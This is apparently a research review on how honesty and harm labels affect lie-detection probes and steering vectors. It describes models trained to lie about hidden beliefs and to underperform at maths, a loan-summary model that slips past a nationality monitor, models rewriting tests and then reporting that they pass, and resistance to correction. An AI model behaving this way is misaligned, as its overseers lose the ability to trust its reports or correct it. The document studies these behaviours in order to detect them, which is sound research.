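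The order varies across cultures. Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, repeated the experiment with 102 Indonesians, 81 Mandarin speakers, 110 Hungarians and 119 Russians. The Hungarians and Russians put belief first, like the English speakers. The Indonesians and Mandarin speakers put factual falsity first, and they also considered misleading implications closer to lies than the other two groups did.

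Vocabulary may explain some of this. An Indonesian dictionary defines *bohong*, the word for lying, as not matching the facts, so the Indonesians may have been answering a slightly different question. The rankings may also not be very stable, since an earlier study of Hungarians found that intention came first.

If a chatbot gives a wrong date that it believes is right, an annotator who cares most about whether a statement is false could reasonably label the answer "dishonest". A written definition can prevent this. But if the definition depends on what the chatbot believes, annotators have to judge something they can't observe. Most researchers therefore set up a situation in which they think they know whether the model is being honest, and base the label on that situation.

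### What the labels record

The label "dishonest" means something different in each of the common designs:

| How researchers create the contrast | What "dishonest" literally records |
|---|---|
| Opposite instructions before the same statement | The instruction said to be dishonest |
| True and false statements | The statement is factually false |
| Role-play scenarios | A character deceives somebody in the story |
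| Two answers to the same prompt | The answer contradicts information in the prompt |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | The model gave a wrong answer after an instruction to lie |
| A hint towards another answer | The answer differs from the one the model gave without the hint |

Researchers give the model opposite instructions and insert the same reply after each, as in the blue whale pairs from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. That study also leaves out the activations for the reply's last five tokens, so the classifier's input excludes the word "largest" or "smallest" that would make the sentence true or false. This removes nearly every confound in the reply. However, the model didn't generate the reply, so these pairs aren't examples of a model deceiving anyone, even though some of the instructions tell it to.

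Datasets of true and false statements use facts that a model has almost certainly learned, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means in English. Anyone can check these labels, but they would be the same for a model that had learned nothing about the city and so couldn't lie about it.

In role-play designs, a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The label is usually clear within the story, but it describes the character rather than the model.

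The DolusChat dataset contains 129,776 replies, with one truthful and one dishonest reply to each prompt. The prompt supplies information, and the dishonest reply contradicts it. If a prompt said that a laptop's battery lasts six hours, a reply of "ten hours" would be dishonest. The instructions are the same for both replies, so a probe can't get the label from them, but it could learn to check whether a reply matches the prompt.

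Cooney and colleagues train their Did-You-Lie probe on a model's activations as it answers "yes" or "no" to whether it lied. They first instruct the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie, and ask it which country a famous city is in. They keep the conversation only if the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. The model answers "no" both when it was honest and when it stands by a lie, so the probe can't rely on that word alone.

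Simpler probes use a single question. Researchers built one by subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" Its labels record only which word they inserted.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses hints, rather than instructions to lie, to elicit deceptive answers. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer all ten times it is asked. It then adds a hint that favours another option, and counts an answer as deceptive if it switches. With up to 16 tries at each hinted question, it obtained both an honest and a deceptive answer to between 197 and 601 questions per model. Ten matching answers are good evidence of what the model believed without the hint, but weaker evidence of what it believed after seeing it, because the hint can also change the model's belief.

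### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

Changes of mind are one of three problems that Smith and colleagues find with existing labels. Another is that apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect choosing to, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is harder to classify because it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, that suggests a learned habit rather than a plan to mislead.

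Smith and colleagues compare the dog to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A less obvious case is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or simply picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit, and say that finding out would require testing the model in many slightly different situations.

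Smith and colleagues take their example of role-play from the MASK benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also narrated its own posture and racing pulse, as in fiction. MASK would label this reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone any more than an actor would be.

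They also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. All except Gemma rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. This isn't conclusive, because a model may not assess whether a scene is realistic until someone asks.

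A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. They conclude that it had probably come to believe the claim. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. A label based on Gemini's usual answers about its identity would mark the claim to be Qwen as a lie, though it may have been a sincere mistake.

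One weakness of this experiment is that a model keeping up a lie would also refuse to drop the claim, and Smith and colleagues accept that questioning such a model is unreliable. They point out that telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which makes mere obedience less likely. Gemini also had no obvious reason to lie about being Qwen, so a changed belief is the more natural explanation here. The same result would be much weaker evidence of a changed belief in a model that had a reason to lie.

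### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes are false. Examples of such statements are easier to produce, and a deceiver has to be able to make them. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement. A detector of falsehoods would also miss the car seller who misled with a truth, unless a follow-up question forced him to lie.

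Labels can also be based on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the reasoning contains a plan to deceive, the label "dishonest" is very likely correct. But deceptive answers are labelled honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A probe trained on such labels might only detect text about deceiving people, and a more capable model might learn not to write its plans down.

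Researchers can also train a belief into a model, for example with many invented documents that treat a false claim as true, and then train the model to deny that belief. Training doesn't guarantee belief, especially in an implausible claim, so researchers still have to check for the belief as they would in any other model. If they train the model to hide the belief well, it no longer shows the behaviour that would confirm it.

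When models work on real tasks, their actions can reveal their beliefs. If a model rewrites the tests and then reports passing them all, its report contradicts its actions, which rarely happens in plain conversation. But behaviour on real tasks also has more possible innocent explanations, since a habit acquired in training can look like a plan.

The last option is to train detectors on simple deception and hope that they work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can test it without some confirmed examples of strategic deception. Researchers can at least test smaller generalizations. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains some probes on instructed deception and others on spontaneous deception, then tests each on the kind it wasn't trained on.

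### Probes and personas

von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against the model's default belief, which they establish by asking it each question five times as a helpful assistant. They used only questions on which the default answer was also correct.

Their 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each persona received about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Three models gave 8,916 answers in total, half as the persona and half as the assistant. The researchers then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a probe of their own.

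The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score above 0.5 means the probe tends to rank correct answers as more honest than wrong ones, and a score below 0.5 means the reverse. In the first column, each answer follows the instruction that produced it. In the second, both answers follow the persona's instruction. The third uses problems in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For instance, the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

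| Training data for the probe | Separate instructions | Same persona instruction | Correct answer breaks format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
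| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Paired answers (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the probes score well in the first column, where the instruction alone reveals the label. Without that clue, the "Did you lie?" probe and one of the instruction probes do worse than chance. Nearly all the earlier probes also rank a wrong answer in the correct brackets as more honest than a correct answer in the wrong brackets.

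von Klinski and colleagues suggest that many probes confuse honesty with obedience, since a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is disobeying the instruction. The table supports this only in part. The DolusChat probe has the worst score of all on the formatting test but the best of the earlier probes on the shared persona instruction. Whatever makes a probe react to the wrong brackets doesn't necessarily make it fail on personas.

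The labels can't be the whole explanation either. The two instruction probes use the same statements and nearly the same instructions, with "untruthful" in one and "dishonest" in the other, but different fitting methods. With a shared persona instruction, one scores 0.824 and the other 0.438.

A low score in the second column also counts as a failure only if the default belief is the right standard. If the model adopts the flat-earther's beliefs while it plays the part, then "the Earth is round" would be the lie, and a probe that scores 0.328 would be mostly right. Von Klinski and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. In another test, the model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but doesn't have to say so. The "Did you lie?" probe still ranked the correct answers as more honest almost every time, with an AUC of 0.993. But a sentence about what a character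 believes may affect a model less than speaking as that character.

The new probe was trained on true and false statements and on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. This data separated truthfulness from following instructions, so the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is more impressive. However, the probe's labels record factual correctness, so it is best described as a detector of falsehoods that the model would normally recognise.

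Other confounds probably remain unidentified. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's instruction.

### Detecting deception in text that contains no lies

An instruction probe can score highly even if its data contains no lies. Jayabahu (2026) showed this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

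In one experiment, Jayabahu gave an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, then inserted a reply that didn't mention any value. These replies couldn't be lies, because they made no claim about the secret. The probe still distinguished the two instructions with an AUC of 0.989 to 1.000. When it was tested on game rounds and instruction wordings that were both absent from its training data, its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.95, though it also had fewer training examples.

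When the model writes its own answers, how closely the instruction matches actual lying depends on how often the model obeys. Suppose half the conversations with rivals have an honest instruction and half a deceptive one. After an honest instruction, the label is right whenever the model tells the truth. After a deceptive one, it is right whenever the model lies. The share of correct labels is therefore

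agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate after "be honest") + lying rate after "be deceptive"]

One of the Llama models lied in 11.8% of cases after the honest instruction and 68.8% after the deceptive one, so the instruction matched its behaviour in ½ × (0.882 + 0.688), or 78.5%, of cases. Gemma obeyed both instructions every time. Labelling its responses by instruction therefore gives the same labels as labelling them by behaviour, and it is impossible to tell from the training data whether a probe has learned to detect the instruction to lie or the lie itself. Cases in which the model disobeys could separate the two.

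Jayabahu found a similar ambiguity in labels for truth. In conversations with allies, the true value is always the value that the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn to detect either one. When such a probe was tested on a Gemma model that reinforcement learning had taught to lie to every rival, its AUC for the true value was 0.006. Since there are only two values, its AUC for the value that the model was supposed to give was 0.994. The low AUC for the true value therefore does not show that the model had hidden the truth.

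A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, so the better labels may not fully explain this result. The prompt also states the value, so the probe may just have found a copy of it. A copy is a less likely explanation in a harder version of the game, where the model has to work out the value from a comparison. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation also reached 1.000 in that version, but only in the deeper layers.

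### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One model that was supposed to believe its user was a woman still assumed the user was a man in 23% of the tests.

They then trained 13 new models from two versions of Qwen, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One model secretly assumes that every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it mentions in its reasoning that the user is female and writes the feminine form "allée". When asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it repeats in its reasoning that it knows but should deny it. It then claims in its answer to have no information, which makes this an unusually clear example of a deliberately produced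 lie.

Cooney and colleagues discarded any conversation in which the reasoning showed no sign of the belief. But the models had learned from examples of such reasoning and might have been reciting it, so the researchers also tested them on unfamiliar tasks. Among the models with a belief about the user's gender, the older Qwen acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The models that were meant to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. Lower figures don't necessarily mean the belief is missing, because a model can answer many of these questions without using it.

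Three detectors that didn't read the reasoning did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance:

| Detector tested by Cooney and colleagues | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
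| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Some of the drop comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies higher. The original study of this probe also had an apparent error in how its code set the threshold. It reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting the error.

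Training explains the drop for only one of the detectors. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions detector also did badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the same secret about the user's gender, so they seem unable to detect this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

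A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, so this detector had an unfair advantage. They also acknowledge that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so any verified test set can contain only lies that some method can detect.

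Probes may still be useful as one tool among several in an audit. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues also shows that more careful training data can remove some known errors. But a safety case might need a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal", and none of the detectors comes close to supporting one.

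### A missing fact

Annotators often disagree about harm because they hold different values. Even if they agreed on every value and definition, they could still be unable to label a statement honest or dishonest, because the label depends on what the model believes, which they can't observe. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help much, since they would all be guessing at the same belief. Asking the model what it believes is least reliable when it has a reason to lie.

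A language model may not even have a definite belief to find. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. This approach works well for animals because we can usually guess what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a closed cupboard, it probably doesn't know that there is food inside. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations could explain the same answer.

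Most chat models also produce only text, so there is rarely a separate action to compare with what they say. The French translation is convincing partly because it comes close to such an action. The model uses the belief when it is helpful and denies it when asked.

A model's beliefs may also change from one conversation to the next. Cooney and colleagues require a lying model to know the truth in the conversation in which it lies, while some earlier researchers required only that it believe the truth in some context. The conspiracy theorist who denies the Moon landing is lying by the looser standard, because the same model affirms the landing as an assistant. He is lying by the stricter standard only if the model still represents the landing as real while it plays him, which we can't determine from his answer alone.

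Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a narrower label, such as "contradicts the model's default answer". Anyone can check that label by asking the model the same question under the default instructions. The label would apply equally to a model that writes a villain's lines in a play and to one that misleads its developers about a failed test.

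## What wrong or contested labels do to a probe or steering vector

Some texts in a contrast dataset will be mislabeled under any definition of harm or honesty. Random errors do surprisingly little damage to a steering vector, but errors concentrated in one topic do much more. Disagreements about harm are often concentrated in this way.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a dataset consists of matched pairs, and the correct labels would give the steering vector v. Annotators swap the two labels of each pair with probability e, whatever the pair is about. A correctly labelled pair contributes v on average and a swapped pair contributes −v, so the expected vector is

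(1 − e)v + e(−v) = (1 − 2e)v

With 10% of pairs swapped, the vector keeps 80% of its length, with 20% it keeps 60%, and with 50% it shrinks to zero. Below 50%, it still points the same way, so a researcher can compensate by steering with a larger α.

If a random fraction e of the pairs have their labels swapped, researchers need 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to find the direction equally precisely. That is about 1.6 times as many for 10% swaps and 2.8 times as many for 20%. This is because the swaps shorten the vector v but leave the noise from accidental differences between pairs as large as before.

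Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that for most of 36 behaviours, a steering vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. With another 20% of labels swapped, the same precision would take roughly 420 pairs. Both 150 and 420 are probably too low, because the 150 pairs came from the same 500 used for the comparison.

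A probe that uses v as its weights is just as robust. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proved in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) that random label flips only multiply such a probe's expected weights by 1 − 2e. The Fisher discriminant's weights also keep their direction. Logistic regression and support vector machines have no such guarantee, because fitting them heavily penalises any text far on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few mislabelled texts can pull the boundary towards them.

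In an artificial example that exposes the support vector machine's sensitivity to wrong labels, it misclassified 21% of test points when 20% of the training labels were wrong, while the difference in means misclassified none. On a standard dataset of iris flower measurements, their error rates were 6% and 0%. But on another dataset with correct labels, the difference in means had an error rate of 19%, against 5% for the support vector machine. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) makes the other probes behave like the difference in means.

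Probes on language models are at particular risk of fitting wrong labels because activations have so many dimensions. When there are more dimensions than training texts, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the labels are right. Braun fitted probes to 1,000 activations from Llama 2, each with 4,096 dimensions, and the probes separated the two classes almost completely, even for behaviours whose classes overlapped along the steering vector. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) uses a more informative test on image models. It trains probes on partly corrupted labels, limits how many dimensions they can use, and tests them on correct labels.

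### Mistakes in one topic

Now suppose half of the pairs are about weapons and half are about piracy. The activation difference, harmful minus harmless, is (1, 1) for every weapons pair and (1, −1) for every piracy pair. With correct labels, the average difference is (1, 0), which keeps only the increase in the first activation that both topics share.

If annotators swap 20% of the pairs in each topic, both contributions shrink to 60% and the vector is (0.6, 0). Suppose instead that they label every weapons pair correctly but swap 40% of the piracy pairs. The piracy contribution shrinks to 20%, and the vector becomes

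½ × (1, 1) + ½ × 0.2 × (1, −1) = (0.6, 0.4)

This vector is tilted by about 34 degrees, although the overall error rate is still 20%. Steering with it would change something specific to weapons as well as harm in general. Collecting more pairs wouldn't help, because the average would just get closer to (0.6, 0.4).

A 40% error rate in one topic is plausible, since three of Berlin and Swanda's four annotators didn't apply the written rule on piracy. How far the errors turn the vector depends on how common the topic is. If piracy made up only a tenth of the pairs, the same error rate would turn the vector by about 5 degrees.

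Label errors can also fall mostly in one class, such as prompts labelled harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 cases in which its filter for harmful prompts contradicted a benchmark's label, and judged the label wrong in 51.5% of them. It judged the label wrong in 77% of the cases where the benchmark had labelled a prompt harmful and the filter had classed it as safe, but in only 3% of the reverse cases. The prompts it judged to be wrongly labelled harmful include a request for a joke about men and one for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you".

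The developers judged their own product by their own rules, so the 51.5% figure is somewhat suspect. They did accept nearly all of the filter's false alarms as mistakes, which makes simple favouritism less likely. But a policy more permissive than the benchmark's would produce the same lopsided result even if neither side were wrong.

A toy example shows what this kind of error could do to a vector. Suppose the first activation reflects harm and the second reflects an edgy tone. Harmful requests average (1, 1), ordinary harmless ones (0, 0), and edgy jokes (0, 1). If the jokes make up 30% of the harmless set, the vector from the harmless mean to the harmful mean is (1, 1) − (0, 0.3) = (1, 0.7). If annotators instead put the jokes in the harmful set, and they make up 30% of it, the vector is (0.7, 1) − (0, 0) = (0.7, 1). This second vector is 20 degrees away from the first and reflects tone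 more than harm.

### Deliberately corrupted datasets

Anderson and colleagues tested how much corruption real steering vectors can withstand, using three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, including seeking power and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they used 800 pairs of answers to compute the vector and 200 to test it. They corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs by replacing them with random characters, swapping their labels, or substituting pairs that illustrated another behaviour. They then measured how strongly the steered models preferred answers showing the intended behaviour.

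Steering still mostly worked when no more than 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Random text had little effect even above that range. Swapped labels weakened steering considerably above 20%, but mainly by shortening the vector, as the formula predicts. Some of this weakening was avoidable, because Anderson and colleagues chose α for the uncorrupted vector and didn't readjust it. They say that retuning α could leave steering almost unaffected by swapped labels.

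Replacing some pairs with pairs from another behaviour did more damage because it also changed the vector's direction. If a share p of the pairs comes from a behaviour with vector w, the resulting vector is (1 − p)v + pw. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67. If they were equally long, replacing 30% of the coordination pairs would turn the coordination vector by 24 degrees and cut its length to 55%. In the experiment, such a vector was worse at making the model coordinate with other AIs and made it more resistant to correction.

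This side effect did not appear in a few tests on the larger models. When it does occur, it could easily go unnoticed, because the intended behaviour may still respond to steering. Corruption also barely changed the models' scores on 100 general-knowledge questions. Using about 8,000 training pairs instead of 800 did not meaningfully change the damage, which makes sense if the problem is a consistent bias rather than noise.

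Anderson and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary mean with a robust one, the Lee–Valiant estimator. It finds the central part of the data, gives less weight to points further out, and averages again. With up to 30% of the labels swapped, the robust mean restored most of the lost performance. It also helped when the substituted behaviour was opposed to the intended one.

The estimator was unreliable when the two behaviours were similar, as with seeking wealth and seeking power. In that case, it treated some genuine pairs as outliers and moved the vector closer to the wrong behaviour. Most of the other robust methods hardly improved on the ordinary mean.

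The study didn't test disputed harm labels, so applying its results to them is an inference. Careless mistakes should act like randomly swapped labels. The disagreement in BeaverTails might imply an error rate of roughly 10%, which would be tolerable if the errors were of this kind. Consistent disagreement about piracy probably acts more like a substituted behaviour, because it pushes the vector in a particular direction. The robust estimator might not help much with this kind of disagreement. If piracy pairs are few and unusual, the estimator could give them less weight even when their labels are correct.

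### Do the pairs point the same way?

Researchers can look for signs of problems in a contrast dataset without knowing the correct labels. They compute the activation difference for each pair, measure its cosine similarity with the steering vector, and average the results. A high average means that the differences mostly point in the same direction.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this measure on 36 behaviours in Llama 2, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. Behaviours with higher agreement between pairs were easier to steer, and steering moved the model away from the intended answer on fewer questions. Overall, steering backfired in this way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50% depending on the behaviour. The evidence comes from one fairly old model and multiple-choice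 questions, so the measure may work less well elsewhere.

Agreement between pairs is less informative about labels. The weapons and piracy example shows why:

| Labels in the two-topic example | Steering vector | Tilt | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.71 |
| 20% of pairs swapped in each topic | (0.6, 0) | 0° | 0.42 |
| 40% of piracy pairs swapped | (0.6, 0.4) | 34° | 0.51 |
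| All piracy pairs swapped | (0, 1) | 90° | 0.71 |

Even with correct labels, the average agreement is only 0.71, because the two topics have different directions. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that labels are wrong. Braun and colleagues attribute it to behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction.

The measure also ranks the vectors badly. The tilted vector in the third row has a higher average cosine than the untilted one in the second row. If annotators reverse every piracy label, agreement is as high as with perfect labels, even though the vector is at right angles to the correct one.

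A shared confound can raise agreement too. In his thesis, Braun added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The pairs then agreed so well that 10 of them usually gave nearly the same vector as all 500. But the vectors didn't steer any better, probably because much of the extra agreement came from the instructions.

The cosines of individual pairs are more useful than the average for finding mistakes. In the third row, the swapped piracy pairs have cosines of −0.20 and the correct ones 0.20, so rereading every pair with a negative cosine would reveal every error. In the last row, no pair has a negative cosine, so this check would find nothing. Deleting negative-cosine pairs without reading them would also be risky, because a correctly labelled pair from an unusual topic can have a negative cosine.

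### Wrong labels in the test set

Label errors also distort the scores of harm and honesty detectors. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, and 18% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the detector's mistakes. The detector matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.788

If 18% of the labels are wrong, a detector that is right 95% of the time appears to be right only 79% of the time, and even a perfect detector would score 82%. A researcher who knows the label error rate can recover the true accuracy, since (0.788 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.95. This works only if the detector's errors are independent of the label errors.

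Suppose instead that the 18% comes from a bias the labellers share, such as treating every edgy joke as harmful. A second detector reproduces this bias on two-thirds of the mislabelled texts, or 12% of the test set, and makes unrelated mistakes on another 3%, so it is right 85% of the time. But its output differs from the labels only on the 6% where it avoids the bias and the 3% where it makes unrelated mistakes. It therefore scores 91% against the labels, while the better detector scores 79%.

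Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the older test misses half the cases and the new one catches 80%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to catch 96%. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors can make it look better. Statistical corrections exist, but all the ones compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

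On one safety benchmark, a bad detector beat better ones, though the cause was a confound rather than wrong labels. MSSBench tests whether models notice danger in a photo, for example when someone asks for camera settings while standing on a railway track. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found that the unsafe photos in one part of the benchmark tended to be larger. A rule that classified a photo as unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of seven commercial models. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. On a corrected subset, the rule fell to chance while Claude scored 92%.

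Mislabelling harmless texts as harmful matters most when harmful texts are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and labellers recognise all 20 but also label 5% of the other 980 as harmful. The test set then has 69 requests labelled harmful, of which 49 are harmless. A perfect detector flags only the 20 harmful requests, so it appears to miss 71% of them when scored against the 69 labels.

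The HaloGuard developers report a milder version of this effect. After they corrected the labels they considered wrong, the share of harmful prompts that their smaller filter missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. They call the corrected results conservative because they left ambiguous cases as errors and didn't review every failure. But like the CourtGuard audit, their review couldn't find labels that the filter and the benchmark both got wrong. To find those, they would also have to check a random sample of the prompts on which the two agreed.

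These calculations assume that each text has a correct label. If raters are evenly split on 37% of the texts and unanimous on the rest, no detector can match a randomly chosen rater more than about 82% of the time. Scoring it against the majority label hides the problem, because the detector can score perfectly even on texts that divide the raters.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues) points out that classifiers for toxic comments often score highly but are poorly received in practice, and argues that scores should take disagreement into account. Doing so lowers scores more for subjective tasks, such as judging toxicity, than for objective ones, according to a summary of the results in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022).

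Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to show that a detector can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, which is sometimes treated as the upper limit. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of texts, they agree 82% of the time, but a perfect detector agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A detector that scores above 82% could therefore be more accurate than either annotator, or it could have learned a bias that they share.

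## Designing an experiment to test safety labels

To find out whether a detector has learned its annotators' bias, researchers have to test the labels. Linguists have developed methods for testing the labels given to sentences. The experiment below is an illustration, not a completed study. It would test whether people who apply a written rule about harm choose the same labels as a dataset, and how much alarming words influence their choices.

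### Four versions of each request

The rule counts a request as harmful if it asks for help to injure, rob, spy on or deceive someone without their consent. Each set contains four matched prompts:

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful under the rule** | How do I hack into my neighbour's email account? | How do I get into my neighbour's email account? |
| **Harmless under the rule** | How do I hack into my own email account? | How do I get into my own email account? |

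Wording should be a separate factor because models react to it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found in *Which Words a Model Fears* that adding one irrelevant alarming word to a prompt made all eight of their models refuse more often. People may react similarly.

Crossing two factors like this is called a factorial design. Schütze and Sprouse show why two versions aren't enough. If "Which book did you make the claim that John bought?" sounds better than "What did you make the claim that John bought?", "which book" might repair this particular construction, or it might improve any question. To find out which, a linguist also has to compare "Which book did you claim that John bought?" with "What did you claim that John bought?"

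Suppose raters use a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and the averages for the four versions are 4.6 (harmful, alarming), 3.8 (harmful, plain), 2.4 (harmless, alarming) and 1.2 (harmless, plain). Then:

effect of harm = (4.6 + 3.8)/2 − (2.4 + 1.2)/2 = 2.4

effect of wording = (4.6 + 2.4)/2 − (3.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1.0

A dataset that compares only alarming harmful requests with plain harmless ones would show a difference of 3.4, and nobody could tell that 1.0 of it came from wording. The four averages also show an interaction, because alarming words add 1.2 points to harmless requests but only 0.8 to harmful ones.

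The two wordings have to ask for the same thing. If "hack" suggests to some people that the account isn't the user's own, they can reasonably rate that version higher. A few people who don't know the study's purpose should first check that the two wordings mean the same thing, so that the researcher can rewrite any that don't.

The study needs many sets because a single one can't separate the effect of harm from some quirk of questions about email. Schütze and Sprouse recommend eight or more wordings per condition, and this design has 24. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It varied the instructions given to AI models that judge whether responses are harmful. Rewording an instruction within the same condition moved the share of harmful verdicts by 10.8 percentage points on average, while the two features being tested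 moved it by only 2 or 3 points.

### Who sees which version

Someone who rates both "my neighbour's account" and "my own account" will probably guess what the study is about, and may adjust the second rating to fit the first. The researcher therefore makes four lists, each containing one version from every set:

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | harmful, alarming | harmful, plain | harmless, alarming | harmless, plain |
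| Set 2 | harmful, plain | harmless, alarming | harmless, plain | harmful, alarming |
| Set 3 | harmless, alarming | harmless, plain | harmful, alarming | harmful, plain |
| Set 4 | harmless, plain | harmful, alarming | harmful, plain | harmless, alarming |

The pattern, called a Latin square, repeats for the other 20 sets. Each rater gets one list of 24 test prompts, six from each condition. With 60 raters from each population, 15 rate each list, so each of the 96 prompts gets 15 ratings per population. The populations might be ordinary adults in two countries, or ordinary adults and professional content moderators. Every rater sees the prompts in a different random order, so that tiredness and practice don't always affect the same prompts.

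The raters also judge 24 fillers, which make the test prompts less conspicuous:

- Twelve are varied requests from across the whole scale, so that raters have reason to use all of it.
- Six are clear cases, three harmful and three harmless. Li and colleagues included six such prompts in PluriHarms, and the averages were 92 and 6.6 out of 100. If raters can't separate these, something is wrong with the task.
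- Three repeat earlier fillers word for word, to measure how consistent each person is.
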